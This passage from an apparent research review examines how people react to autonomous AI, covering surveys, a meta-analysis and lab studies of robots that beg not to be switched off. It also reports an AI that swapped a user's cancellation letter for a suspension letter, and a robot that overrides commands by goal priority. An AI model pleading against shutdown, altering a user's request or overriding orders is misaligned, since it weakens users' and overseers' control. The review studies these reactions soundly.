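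Autonomy can also make a machine seem more useful. *Robocalypse?* proposes that growing autonomy strengthens both positive and negative views of robots, leaving people ambivalent. The positive views it lists are perceived intelligence, adaptability and a lighter workload for the user. This ambivalence differs from the double effect, because believing that a machine deserves consideration is not a reason to want one. People who would never keep a wolf may still think it wrong to hurt one. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) likewise separates people's acceptance of AI applications from their views on how AI itself should be treated.

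Ladak and colleagues cite an experiment by Lima and colleagues in which describing AI systems and robots as "fully autonomous" increased support for giving them rights. They also cite a study in which children showed more moral consideration for a robot dog that seemed to move by itself than for one under a person's control. But according to their review, most people do not yet explicitly regard AI systems as subjects of moral consideration, although many somewhat support protecting them from cruelty.

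Some rights that people might grant a machine, such as protection from cruelty, are compatible with an off switch, but a right to stay switched on would conflict with one. The double effect could therefore make people want an off switch because they feel threatened, but hesitate to use it because they give the machine moral consideration. Laboratory experiments in which a robot objects to being switched off put people in that position.

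### What reactions to a fictional text can show

Even with random assignment, participants may not be reacting to the trait the researchers intended, because they fill in what a description omits. Participants who read that Corion was sentient also thought it was autonomous. In the first ShopWise experiment, participants rated the AI as more autonomous when it served the developers (4.32 out of 7) than when it served users (3.51), although its need for instructions did not depend on whom it served.

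Such inferences are a particular problem for studies of interruption, because films and novels tend to portray an AI that chooses its own goals as one that nobody can switch off. Researchers could reduce the problem by describing the off switch in every version and then asking participants whether they believed it would work. Descriptions in this field also commonly bundle several traits together, which is a separate problem. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* acknowledges that some of its prompts differed in emotion, agency, communication, adaptability and expected performance as well as in how human the AI seemed, and concludes that its studies cannot isolate a pure effect of human-likeness.

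Fiction lets researchers study reactions to machines that don't exist, which Pauketat and colleagues call "science fiction science". It was the obvious way to study an assistant that turns itself on and picks a new goal. Fiction is now less necessary for studying the first behavior, because some agents in use do start work unasked, and researchers can directly study people's willingness to buy or use them.

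Ladak and colleagues cite privacy as an example of the gap between answers and behaviour, since people consistently state privacy preferences that their online behaviour does not match. Participants' answers may be most informative about support for laws, because voters often have to judge technologies they know only from descriptions.

Someone who reads about an AI that changes its goal knows about the change, but someone using such an AI may not notice it. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) reports an experiment in which people used an AI to produce a letter cancelling an arrangement. When the AI complied, 88.3% sent a faithful cancellation letter. For another group of 60 people, the AI substituted a letter that only suspended the arrangement. Of these, 45 sent the AI's version, seven sent a cancellation and eight sent nothing. It is unclear from the counts alone how many overlooked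 the substitution and how many went along with it. When the AI openly resisted the decision, fewer people sent a letter, but every letter they sent was a cancellation.

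## Studies of assistants and robots that act without being asked

Researchers have also asked people about machines they might own or work with, such as household robots, investment programs and coding agents. They asked which version people would choose and how much they would let the machine do. The answers vary widely, even for the same machine. In one experiment, most people disliked having a robot pick the time of their blood test, but most preferred the same robot to carry biscuits without guidance.

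Few of these studies separately test how people respond to machines that act without orders. Most vary how much a machine decides once a task is under way, or whether it needs approval before it acts. A person who lets an agent book a flight without checking the details has still ordered the flight. The results therefore mainly concern how much control people want over a machine's work, and only partly concern machines that start the work themselves.

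### Feeling in control at home

*Autonomy in consumer choice* (Wertenbroch, Schrift and Alba, 2020) distinguishes shoppers' actual autonomy from the autonomy they perceive, and the two may not match. People's control over machines can also differ from the control they feel they have. A person may feel that a robot has taken over the kitchen even though its off switch works, or feel fully in charge while turning a thermostat dial that does nothing.

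*Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) measured this feeling for household robots. The researchers showed 21 people a video of Stretch, a mobile robot from Hello Robot, and described four versions of it. For each version, participants answered six questions about their sense of agency, meaning their feeling of control over their actions and the consequences. The table gives ratings calculated from the researchers' statistical model for a participant who did not mention trusting third parties.

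| Robot | Who determines what it does | Sense of agency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The user steers it by remote control | The user, moment by moment | 3.4 |
| It learns chores from the user's demonstrations | The user, in advance | 2.5 |
| It obeys general commands and may also start chores unasked | The manufacturer, through its program | 1.5 |
| A hired professional steers it by remote control | The professional | 1.4 |

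Only one of the robots could start chores unasked, and it scored low, but the robot steered by a professional scored just as low, although it did chores that the user had scheduled. The robot that learned from demonstrations scored one point higher than the fully autonomous one, although it also worked by itself. In the model, the involvement of a third party (the manufacturer or the professional) lowers the rating by 2.0 points, while working without a human operator lowers it by 0.9. When a third party is involved, working without an operator makes almost no additional difference. Participants seem to have minded most that someone else would determine what a machine did in their home. This fits the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, in which people were more suspicious of an AI that served a company than of one that served its users.

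The comparison does not show how much the unasked chores contributed to the low score, because the robot that started them also ran on the manufacturer's program. A fifth robot that ran the same program but could not start chores unasked would have separated the effect of the chores from that of the program.

Yang and colleagues held interruption constant, which few studies do. They told participants that users could switch off each robot only by flipping its on-off switch, so differences in the ratings do not reflect how easy the robots were to switch off. However, the robot that learned from demonstrations also came with a controller that let a dissatisfied user take over, which may have raised its score. Also, in several of the household tasks that participants considered next, the user was away from home and could not have reached the switch.

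In the second part of the study, participants ranked the four robots for different tasks. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they favoured the two robots that worked by themselves. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching medication after surgery, they overwhelmingly ranked the robot they steered themselves first, and they ranked the fully autonomous one last. Their preferences for feeding the dog and playing board games with an ill mother fell between those for the other two groups of tasks. Many participants wanted a human, even a stranger, to control the robot for these two tasks, and one compared this to hiring a pet sitter.

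The study recruited only 21 participants at one American university, all aged 18 to 34 and mostly women, so a few different answers could change the order of the middle ranks. The contrast between fetching the mail and preparing the snack is more likely to replicate, because it is large and other studies also find that stakes matter. In four studies of almost 4,000 consumers, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2024) found that the stakes of a decision affect whether people adopt an AI service agent. They attribute the effect to self-threat, meaning that consumers felt their view of themselves was at risk when the stakes were high.

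Some participants in the robot survey said that deciding to buy and use a robot would itself increase their sense of agency, because it would make them responsible for what the robot did. These people may feel that they agreed to the robot's unrequested chores when they bought it.

### When people prefer the robot to decide

In *How does peoples’ perception of control depend on the criticality*, Chanseau, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2019) invited 50 people aged 19 to 80 to a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. Each person did four tasks with Sunflower, a wheeled robot with a tray and a tablet. They did each task twice, once with the robot making the decisions and once making the decisions themselves, and then said which version they preferred.

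| Task | What the robot did when it decided | Preferred the robot to decide | Preferred to decide themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a Lego figure | Showed the next instruction when the person finished a step | 20% | 78% |
| Booking a blood test | Chose the appointment time | 12% | 84% |
| Dancing | Answered each of the person's steps with a different one | 26% | 48% |
| Carrying biscuits to the living room | Set off as soon as its tray was loaded | 78% | Under 20% |

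High stakes do not explain this pattern. Participants gave booking the blood test and carrying the biscuits the same median criticality rating, 4 out of 5, but had opposite preferences for the two tasks. People who rated a task as more critical also did not reliably prefer a different version from those who rated it as less critical.

The effort of staying in control is a better explanation. To guide the robot carrying the biscuits, participants had to say "go", "left", "right" and "stop" all the way from the kitchen to the living room, and many remarked that the robot was faster by itself. They felt more in control when they guided it but still preferred not to. Picking an appointment time, by contrast, takes a few seconds, and the robot may not know which time suits the person best. Participants felt infantilised when it chose for them. This sounds like reactance, although the researchers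 did not measure it.

In both versions of the experiment, Sunflower acted without being asked. It came over to the sofa to announce that a blood test was due, and it started the biscuit task by reminding the person that guests were coming. The 84% who wanted to choose their own appointment were therefore not rejecting the robot's initiative, and the experiment doesn't show whether people would have preferred a robot that waited for them to call it. It does show that people can still want to make the next decision themselves just after a robot has taken the initiative.

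The instructions for the biscuit task offered "stop" as a command only in the version where the participant guided the robot, and most people preferred the other version. They gave up little, since the robot was only carrying a box of biscuits a short way through a house. People might choose differently if the robot were carrying hot soup past a toddler. The university's ethics rules excluded dangerous tasks, and the researchers could not even replace the biscuits with glasses.

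An earlier experiment by the same group supported robots that don't ask even more strongly. A companion robot started a cleaning robot with or without the participant's acknowledgement, or sent the participant to start it. People preferred the companion to go ahead without acknowledgement. Surprisingly, people with more controlling personalities wanted the robot to be more autonomous. This may be because they wanted to control the state of the house rather than each step of the cleaning, and a robot that never needs reminding gives them more of that control.

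The evidence for this link between personality and preference is weak. Chanseau and colleagues looked for it again in 2019 and found no correlation in any of the four tasks. Their paper also describes the earlier result inconsistently. The introduction reports that controlling people wanted more autonomy, but the hypothesis, which the paper attributes to the same earlier study, predicts that they want less. People's preference for a robot that starts the cleaning without asking doesn't depend on this link, but the evidence for that preference comes from a single low-risk chore.

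### Work that people want to keep

*You Shall Not Pass!* surveyed Microsoft developers about what they wanted AI to do in their work over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. On the study's five-level scale of autonomy, the median answer was the middle level, at which AI produces the work but a developer has to approve it before it takes effect.

In 74% of the responses, the developer accepted this level or a lower one. In another 10%, the developer let AI decide and proceed without approval but kept an optional veto, and in the remaining 16%, the developer accepted full automation. So in most of the responses where developers gave up required approval, they gave up the veto too. Developers who hand over a tedious chore may not want to watch it, or they may assume they can halt a tool and have seen no need to mention it. The survey had no separate question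 about stopping.

Acceptance varied greatly with the type of work. The odds of accepting a higher level of autonomy were 1.67 times as high for testing, code review and security as for ordinary development tasks such as coding and fixing bugs. Compared with the same ordinary tasks, the odds were 0.42 times as high for design and planning, and 0.33 times as high for a group that includes mentoring, learning and communicating with stakeholders. One developer wrote that mentoring "shouldn't be handed off to technology".

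Developers also accepted less autonomy for tasks they enjoyed and identified with, even when they thought AI could do them. A task's importance to the project and to their own goals had no measurable effect. Feeling accountable for a task made developers less willing to let AI produce the work at all. Finding a task mentally demanding made them more willing to let AI make the decisions.

These factors, together with developers' experience and traits, account for about 7% of the variation in the autonomy that developers accepted. Including each developer's general tendency to accept autonomy raises this to 49%. Two developers facing the same task may therefore disagree for reasons that the survey did not measure. Developers with more AI experience and more tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy, but a survey at one point in time cannot show whether experience made them more accepting or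 acceptance led them to use AI more. The sample comes from a company that strongly encourages AI use, so developers elsewhere may be more cautious.

The wish to keep enjoyable or meaningful work extends to household products. In a series of field and experimental studies, de Bellis, Johar and Poletti, in *Meaning of Manual Labor Impedes Consumer Adoption of Autonomous Products*, found that people who find meaning in manual labour rate autonomous products less favourably and adopt them less often. A keen gardener might not want a robot mower, however well it cuts or however easily it can be stopped. Adoption among people who find meaning in manual labour rose when the researchers emphasised that the time saved could go to other meaningful activities.

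### Giving up control for a better result

People may give up control to a machine if they get enough in return. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, tested this in three experiments with 841 participants, who chose between an algorithm and a human expert to make decisions about investing or dating.

In the first experiment, 211 British adults chose between an algorithm and an expert for a hypothetical investment of 10% of their monthly income. Each option offered an estimated return of either 3% or 21%. Each also either gave advice and waited for permission, or made the decision and automatically transferred the money from the participant's bank account. Every participant saw one of the 16 possible combinations at random, such as an expert who asks first and offers 3% against an algorithm that doesn't ask and offers 21%.

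A person who refuses to let an algorithm move their money without permission may dislike algorithms, or may dislike anyone moving their money without permission. The researchers could distinguish these objections because the human expert could also act without permission. They found little sign of a general dislike of algorithms. In the investment experiment, the average answer was 3.75 on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), not significantly different from the neutral midpoint of 4. Across the three experiments, both control and benefits affected people's choices, and their relative weight depended on the context.

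The investment scenarios offered a generous return for giving up control. The better return, 21%, was seven times the worse one and about twice the researchers' figure for the global stock market average, and its description mentioned no risk of loss. Participants who gave up control for 21% might not do so for an extra half a percentage point. They would also have agreed in advance to automatic transfers by choosing an adviser that makes them. The experiments are therefore evidence about delegation, which is easier to accept than a program that starts investing on its own initiative.

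### Help for oneself and help for others

In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 200 US adults about agents that notice something about a person and help without being asked. At home, an agent suggests a break when the user is overwhelmed with work, or alerts the user when an elderly parent falls. In hospital, it offers directions to someone who looks confused, or monitors a person's emotional state and alerts the care team to distress. In each case the agent was a chatbot, an autonomous robot or a remotely operated robot.

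For each of the 12 combinations, participants rated whether they would seek out the service, whether they would avoid it, and whether they would be glad it existed for others who wanted it. They supported having the agents available to others far more than they wanted to use the agents themselves. The researchers had told them to assume that the agent performed at least as well as an average person, so doubts about competence should not explain the gap. Lack of need may explain some of it, since a person without elderly parents has no use for a fall alarm. Privacy concerns may also contribute, because the researchers told participants that the agents would store and process data about their interactions, and an agent that steps in unasked must already be monitoring the user.

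Opinion polls show the opposite gap. Many people who favour strict rules on AI use it regularly, whereas these participants were happy for others to have a service that they would not seek out themselves. Whether people would allow a service therefore does not reliably predict whether they would use it, or vice versa.

The survey had no version in which the agent waited for a request, so it cannot show how much the initiative itself put people off. That comparison would be especially useful for the fall alarm, because an elderly person who has fallen may be unable to ask for help.

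### Cultural differences in wanting control

Most of these participants were American or British, and people elsewhere may want a different relationship with machines. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed European American, African American and Chinese respondents about their ideal AI. Compared with European Americans, Chinese respondents considered it less important to control AI and more important to connect with it. European Americans were more likely to want an AI with little autonomy, little spontaneity and no emotions. African Americans' answers shared features with those of both other groups.

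Spontaneity is close to acting without orders, so the result suggests that some people like initiative in itself rather than just tolerating it for convenience. Ge and colleagues explain the difference with two models of how people relate to their surroundings. In the independent model, which researchers associate with European American culture, a person acts on a passive environment. In the interdependent model, which is more common in China, people see themselves as connected to their environment and expect it to influence them. An object that acts on its own initiative fits the interdependent model better. In a pilot study that supported this explanation, Chinese respondents were more likely to say that the environment should ideally influence human behaviour.

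The researchers describe their findings as preliminary and stress that people within each group differ considerably. The questions were also about an ideal future AI, and a person can like the idea of a spontaneous companion without wanting today's software to send emails unprompted. People who want less control over AI may want to give fewer instructions, but this is little evidence of whether they would give up an off switch.

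Chinese and American participants reacted more similarly than expected to the autonomous shopping app in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, so cultural differences may be smaller for specific products. But the experiment measured suspicion rather than aspirations, and people in both countries may distrust such an app even if they have different hopes for AI in general.

### Which factors hold up across experiments

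*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 effect sizes from 136 studies with about 119,000 participants. All the studies compared people's acceptance of an AI with their acceptance of a human doing the same job. On average, people accepted the AI slightly less (d = −0.15), but individual effects ranged from −2.04 to 1.53. Chance explains little of this spread, so the details of the AI and the task must matter a lot.

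The researchers then estimated how much each detail changed the result with the others held constant. A negative number in the table means the detail made people less accepting of AI relative to a human.

| Feature | Change in acceptance of AI (d) |
|---|---|
| The AI seems more capable than a human | +0.48 |
| The AI carries out the task instead of advising | −0.34 |
| The task involves sensitive personal data | −0.23 |
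| The task involves moral judgement | −0.20 |
| The user is closely involved in the AI's work | +0.05 (not significant) |
| The outcome affects people other than the user | −0.06 (not significant) |

The preference for AI that advises is the most relevant result here, and it is fairly well supported. Almost half of the effects came from advisory systems and the rest from systems that act, so the comparison was balanced, and the difference was significant in all three main statistical models. The result also fits the developers' wish to approve AI's work before it takes effect. However, the analysis counted any system that carries out a task with little or no human intervention as one that acts, even if a person had ordered the task. The result therefore supports the view that people are wary of letting AI carry out tasks, but does not measure whether they are more reluctant when the AI starts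 without being asked.

The AI's perceived capability affected acceptance more than whether it acted or only advised. If the two effects add together, an AI that seems more capable than a human and carries out the task would be at least as acceptable as an ordinary AI that only advises. This agrees with the finding that people trade control for benefits. However, the estimate rests on only 21 effects in which the AI seemed more capable, and Li and colleagues did not report testing the two features together.

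The lack of an effect from user involvement may be compatible with the household robot survey, in which people's sense of agency depended heavily on their own part in directing the robot. Feeling in control and wanting to use a product are different outcomes, as the biscuit task showed. Li and colleagues expected involvement to have both positive and negative effects, because it gives users control but also takes effort. An average near zero could mean that involvement is irrelevant, or that people welcome it in some tasks and resent it in others. The Sunflower experiment supports the second explanation, since the same people wanted to choose an appointment but not to steer a tray of biscuits.

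Acceptance was about 0.02 higher with each later year of publication. If that rate held, an average reluctance of 0.15 would disappear in seven or eight years. However, the trend covers AI in general, and the analysis does not show whether people are becoming more comfortable with machines that act on their own.

### Why the studies disagree

As in the wider robotics literature, part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "autonomy". In the household robot survey, it included starting chores unasked. In the Sunflower experiment, it meant deciding the next step of a task, and in the developer survey, it meant proceeding without approval. A person could consistently want a robot to propose a blood test, refuse to let it choose the time, and let a coding agent run software tests without approval.

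The stakes of a task explain some of the remaining differences, but how easily a mistake can be undone may matter as much. Developers were reluctant to hand over design and planning, which they saw as highly consequential and hard to reverse. They were more willing to hand over tests and reviews, where checking is part of the job and mistakes are easier to catch. In an earlier study by the Hertfordshire group, people asked which household tasks were critical tended to name those where a mistake, such as overcooking rice, would be hard to undo.

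An off switch is also less useful when an action is hard to reverse. A resident who dislikes what a robot mower is doing can stop it with most of the lawn untouched, but stopping an investment program doesn't undo a transfer it has already made, and stopping an agent doesn't unsend its email. When an action is instant and hard to undo, a person who wants control needs to be asked beforehand. That may be why so many people in surveys want to approve an agent's actions even though they could, in principle, switch it off.

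People also seem to care who benefits from the machine's initiative. They are more comfortable when it carries out their own intentions, as the robot that learned from demonstrations did, than when a manufacturer or a stranger directs it. Handing over a tedious chore clearly benefits the user, but a user who enjoys a task, such as coding or gardening, loses something valuable when the machine takes it over, even if the machine does it perfectly. This could explain why one person finds a product helpful and another finds the same product intrusive.

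Finally, most participants only imagined the machine. Only seven of the 287 effects in the meta-analysis came from real-world settings. Someone reading about a robot that prepares a child's snack can easily picture an allergic reaction, but is less likely to picture how tedious it would be to steer the robot by remote control every afternoon. Participants who guided Sunflower through the house found this tedious within minutes. Descriptions may therefore make people overestimate how much control they would want over routine chores. A short trial may make them underestimate it, because people who see a robot behave well for an hour don't experience the rare failure that would make them want control back.

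## Laboratory experiments with robots that object to being switched off or refuse orders

Since at least 2007, researchers have staged laboratory experiments in which a person wants to switch off a robot and it asks to stay on, a situation that rarely arises in short trials of household robots. The robots object but do not resist, so the experiments test how much a plea alone changes what people do. Fewer studies cover robots and chatbots that refuse an order or a request.

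### Hesitation before switching off a robot

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, asked people to work with the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a cat's face, on the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes. The title comes from the song the computer HAL sings as an astronaut shuts it down in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The researchers varied how good the robot's suggestions were, and whether it asked politely to make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn.

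The written instructions warned participants that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. After the game, the experimenter told them over a walkie-talkie to switch it off, and in every version the robot immediately begged to stay on. Participants had to turn a dial to switch it off, and the robot's speech slowed down as they turned it, as HAL's does in the film.

| Average time to switch the robot off (seconds) | Polite robot | Insistent robot |
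|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions | 34.5 | 15.3 |
| Poor suggestions | 17.7 | 11.8 |

All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off, but they took about three times as long with the polite, clever version as with the insistent, unhelpful one. The robot's manners and the quality of its advice each had a statistically significant effect on how long people took. But each group had only 8 to 11 people, and times varied widely within groups, so Bartneck and colleagues ask readers to treat the results with great care.

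The 34.5 seconds included more than reluctance. The clock ran from the experimenter's instruction until the dial reached "off", so it also covered the robot's begging and anything the participant said in reply, which was sometimes a good deal. In a radio report carried by KAZU (2013), Bartneck recalls participants who told the robot, "No! I really have to do it now, I'm sorry!" and then still didn't do it. People may simply have talked longer with the polite robot. Because the robot begged in every version, the experiment cannot show what difference the begging made.

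Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* overstates the pressure on participants when it describes an observing scientist who forced them to switch the robot off. In the original paper, the experimenter gave the instruction once, from another room, and participants were free to leave the robot on, though none did.

### Leaving an objecting robot on

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) added the missing comparison with a robot that stays silent. At the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany, 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week of activities and then answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The researchers claimed to be testing a new algorithm, but an experimenter in another room chose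 the robot's responses.

Nao talked in one of two styles. In the social style, it joked and talked about itself, such as by claiming it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. In the functional style, it politely recorded each answer and moved on. At the end, the experimenter announced over loudspeakers that saving the data might take some time and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." For about half the participants, Nao then begged them not to and said it was scared that it would not brighten up again.

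Of the 43 people who heard this objection, 13 (30%) left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. The style of the conversation had no significant effect on whether people left the robot on.

The 14 people who left Nao on could give more than one reason. Eight said they felt sorry for it because of its fear, and six said they did not want to act against its will. Three mentioned that the choice was theirs, two wondered whether the interaction would continue, two were afraid of doing something wrong and one was surprised. Few of them are likely to have thought they were disobeying. When Horstmann and colleagues asked all the participants whether the announcement had sounded like a request (1) or a free choice (5), the answers averaged 2.9 and varied widely.

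The researchers also timed the people who tried to switch the robot off. They started timing after Nao had finished speaking, so these times, unlike those for the iCat, do not include the plea.

| Average hesitation (seconds) | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Social conversation | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Functional conversation | 14.4 | 4.3 |

Participants hesitated longest when a businesslike robot objected to being switched off, though Horstmann and colleagues had expected the longest hesitation with a sociable one. The researchers suggest that ten minutes of businesslike talk had led participants to see Nao as a machine, so they needed time to make sense of its sudden expression of fear. On this account, participants who had heard it joke about pizza were already used to humanlike talk.

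This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how hard people were thinking. The standard deviation in the slowest group was 15.4 seconds, which is more than the average and suggests that a few people waited very long while most acted fairly quickly. The times also exclude everyone who left the robot on, and those people may have been the most reluctant.

Participants liked the sociable Nao better, and those who liked it more reported more stress afterwards. But Horstmann and colleagues found no sign that liking it made people hesitate longer before switching it off.

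An experimenter had shown everyone how to hold down the button to switch Nao off, but about half of the 71 people who tried needed more than one attempt, and 11 participants needed help. Hesitation times were measured only up to the first attempt, so these difficulties did not inflate them.

### When the experimenter has said to switch it off

In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) had the robot's plea contradict a clear instruction, whereas participants in the German experiment broke no rule by leaving Nao on. Before the task, the experimenter told 106 students in Hungary to switch Nao off when they finished. The students then either guided the robot by voice across a grid of landscape pictures or described a route to it. When they reached for the button, Nao said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

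At that point, 35 people (33%) did not switch it off. Őrsi and colleagues describe this as compliance with the robot's request, but they also counted people who told the experimenter that they did not know what to do. The experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, assured these people that switching Nao off was safe and would not harm it. According to the paper, participants then turned the robot off either way. So at most 33% put the robot's wish above the instruction, and the true share may be much lower.

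The researchers expected people to give in more often to a robot that had been their equal than to one they had supervised. Participants either guided Nao as its supervisor, took turns with Nao guiding each other, or only told it about a route. A similar share of each group, between 28% and 36%, did not switch it off. Supervisors were quicker to reject Nao's plea and slower to go along with it. A subordinate's request may have seemed more out of place, but the experimenter timed these decisions by hand with a phone, and only ten supervisors went along with the plea.

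Őrsi and colleagues also report that tense and uncomfortable participants were more likely to leave the robot on, and that people with negative attitudes to robots were less likely to do so. The link with tension comes partly from how the questionnaire measured it, with statements such as having been very unsure whether to turn Nao off. Anyone who had just left the robot on would probably agree with that statement. The link with attitudes is weakly supported, because it appeared only in a statistical model that the researchers chose after trying several, and not in a direct comparison of the two groups.

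Set side by side, the experiments do not show the simple pattern one might expect, in which a firmer instruction leaves fewer robots running.

| Experiment | What the experimenter said | What the robot said | Did not switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | Switch it off, which will erase its memory | Begged to stay on | 0 of 38 |
| Horstmann and colleagues | You can switch it off if you like | Begged and said it was scared | 13 of 43 |
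| Horstmann and colleagues | You can switch it off if you like | Nothing | 1 of 42 |
| Őrsi and colleagues | Switch it off when you finish | Asked to stay on and said it was afraid | Up to 35 of 106 |

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Bartneck and colleagues recorded whether people eventually switched the robot off, while Őrsi and colleagues recorded their first response. A participant who argued with the iCat for half a minute and then turned the dial therefore counts as switching it off, while one who first asked the Hungarian experimenter for advice does not. The robots' pleas also differed. Nao mentioned fear in both experiments, and this most moved the people who spared it in Germany, whereas the iCat's recorded lines mainly expressed disbelief.

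### Social rules, curiosity and doubt

The researchers explain these results largely by the media equation, a theory that Reeves and Nass set out in 1996. It holds that people apply the rules of human social life to computers, robots and other media, usually without thinking about it. Horstmann and colleagues write that a few cues are enough to produce this reaction, such as speech, interactivity and a role that a person would normally fill. People can react this way without believing that the machine has feelings. Reeves and Nass argue that for thousands of years only humans behaved in a richly social way, so people had no reason to learn to tell real social cues from imitations.

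On this account, ignoring a plea feels rude or cruel even when it comes from a robot. The contrast between Horstmann's objecting and silent robots fits the theory well, as does people's long hesitation over switching off the polite, helpful iCat, which Bartneck and colleagues interpret as returning a favour. But Horstmann and colleagues also predicted from the theory that people would be more reluctant to switch off a sociable Nao, and that prediction failed.

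Neither team tested whether the people who saw the robot as more alive were the ones who hesitated. Bartneck and colleagues reason that people hesitate because the robot seems somewhat alive, but they used hesitation to measure how alive it seemed. Their questionnaire asked about the robot's intelligence and the game. Horstmann and colleagues did ask participants how lifelike Nao seemed, but used only the likeability ratings in their calculations.

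Curiosity could explain some of the waiting, since a person who has never heard a robot plead may want to know what it will do next. Participants with a strong interest in technology hesitated longer when Nao objected, while those with little interest took about the same time whether it objected or not. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the enthusiasts found the protest fascinating. But only two of the 14 people who left the robot on mentioned wanting to continue the interaction, so curiosity explains the delays better than it explains why those people didn't switch it off.

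Surprise probably also contributed. In interviews after the Hungarian experiment, 51 of the 106 participants described surprise and 27 described uncertainty. Surprise would also explain why people hesitated so long over switching off the businesslike Nao, even if they felt no sympathy for it. Like curiosity, though, surprise should wear off, and it gives people no obvious reason to leave the robot on once they have recovered.

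Doubt about what the experimenter wants is harder to rule out. Participants knew they were in a study of robots, and some must have wondered whether the plea was a test, a fault or a new instruction. Some in Hungary asked the experimenter what to do, which is a sensible response to that doubt. In Germany, the announcement about saving data might also have made people wary of cutting the power, but the group whose robot made no plea heard the same announcement, and almost all switched it off.

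Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment that repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience studies with a robot in place of the human victim. Every participant followed the instructions up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in Milgram's version, although many felt compassion for the robot. A determined authority can evidently overcome people's sympathy for a machine, even when that sympathy makes them uncomfortable.

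A better test would have the robot say something equally unexpected but unemotional, such as that its software update needs another minute. None of the three experiments did this. If as many people left the robot on as when it pleaded, surprise or caution would be the better explanation, but if fewer did, the fear in the plea must matter.

### The way a robot goes limp

Switching off a robot can be unpleasant even when it says nothing. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) studied how people interpret a robot's movement. Forty students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robotic arm leaned over and seemed to take an interest. The researcher then asked them to press the power switch to prevent overheating.

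For half of the students, all the motors cut out at once, as they do in most robots, and the robot arm collapsed. For the other half, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the motors went off. Seventeen of the 20 who saw the collapse described it in negative terms such as "dying" or "lifeless". Only three of the 20 who saw the folding movement were negative about it, and most of the others said that the arm was going to sleep or returning to its base. Those who saw the arm fold also rated it as more likeable, intelligent and lifelike.

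The arm had no face and no voice, so the tendency to see life in a machine does not depend on a humanoid body. The students did have some encouragement to see life in it, because the researchers had designed the arm's earlier movements to look attentive. The researchers also acknowledge that participants may have tried to give helpful answers. The reactions came after the off switch was pressed, so the experiment does not show that an ugly shutdown makes anyone hesitate, although remembering one might make people hesitate the next time.

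Oberlender and Erel recommend that designers plan the shutdown movement carefully. This seems reasonable for everyday use, but their gentler version keeps the motors running until the arm has folded, and there isn't always time for that in an emergency. A designer could use a gentle shutdown for the normal power button and an immediate power cut for the emergency one.

### Sparing a robot and accepting an unstoppable machine

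The 13 people who left Nao on are weak evidence that some of the public accepts machines that resist interruption, because they accepted much less than that. Nao was harmless and stood on a table, and leaving it on for a few minutes had no consequences for them. They could also still change their minds and switch it off, which may be why they were willing to leave it on. The same people might not hesitate to switch off a robot that pleaded with them while driving a forklift towards a colleague.

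The experiments are better evidence of how well a plea can persuade. In Germany, a few words from a small robot changed the decision of more than a quarter of the people who heard them. Companion chatbots put similar pressure on users when they respond to a goodbye by asking them to stay. A delay of fourteen seconds is harmless in a laboratory but could matter if a machine is injuring someone, although people would presumably act faster in an emergency.

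It is uncertain how far these numbers apply outside the laboratory. Most participants were students in their early twenties, and they met the robot only once. None of the Hungarian students had previous experience with humanoid robots. An owner who hears the same plea every evening may stop noticing it, or may grow attached to the robot and find the plea harder to ignore.

In all three experiments, a hidden person controlled Nao or the iCat, so the robots did not decide to object themselves. This method, which researchers call "Wizard of Oz", gives every participant nearly the same treatment. The participants' reactions were no less sincere, since they believed the robot was acting by itself. But a scripted plea always makes sense and comes at the right moment, whereas a real system might object at absurd times, which could make people more annoyed or more worried about what else it might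 do.

### A robot that puts the mission before a command

A robot that refuses an order goes further than one that pleads, because the person may not get what they asked for. *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (Schermerhorn and Scheutz, 2009) tested whether people would tolerate refusals from a robot that was trying to help them.

Each of ten students at Indiana University played the leader of a team exploring another planet. They had four minutes to find boxes that stood for rocks and "measure" each one by solving a multiplication problem on paper. Meanwhile, they had to direct a robot by voice to a place where it could transmit the results to a spacecraft. The mission failed if no data got through in time. The robot was only a simple shape on a screen, but the researchers told the students it was a real robot in an identical room.

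Each student worked with two versions, for three runs each. One version did only what the student ordered. The other had three goals (to obey commands, to find a good place to transmit from and to transmit in time), and it always gave precedence to the goal with the highest priority:

priority = importance × urgency

Importance is the expected benefit of a goal minus its costs. Urgency rises in a straight line from a minimum to a maximum as the deadline approaches. For a goal with T seconds allowed, the urgency after t seconds is

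urgency = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × t / T

The researchers fixed the urgency of obeying commands at 0.5, while the urgency of transmitting rose from 0 to 0.46 over each 240-second run. Every goal had a benefit of 1,800, but obeying had a cost of 600 and transmitting a cost of 200. Obeying therefore had a constant priority of (1,800 − 600) × 0.5 = 600. The priority of transmitting after t seconds was (1,800 − 200) × 0.46 × t / 240, which passes 600 after about 195 seconds. From then on, the robot would start the transmission without waiting for an order. It would begin to look for a suitable place earlier, 150 seconds into the run.

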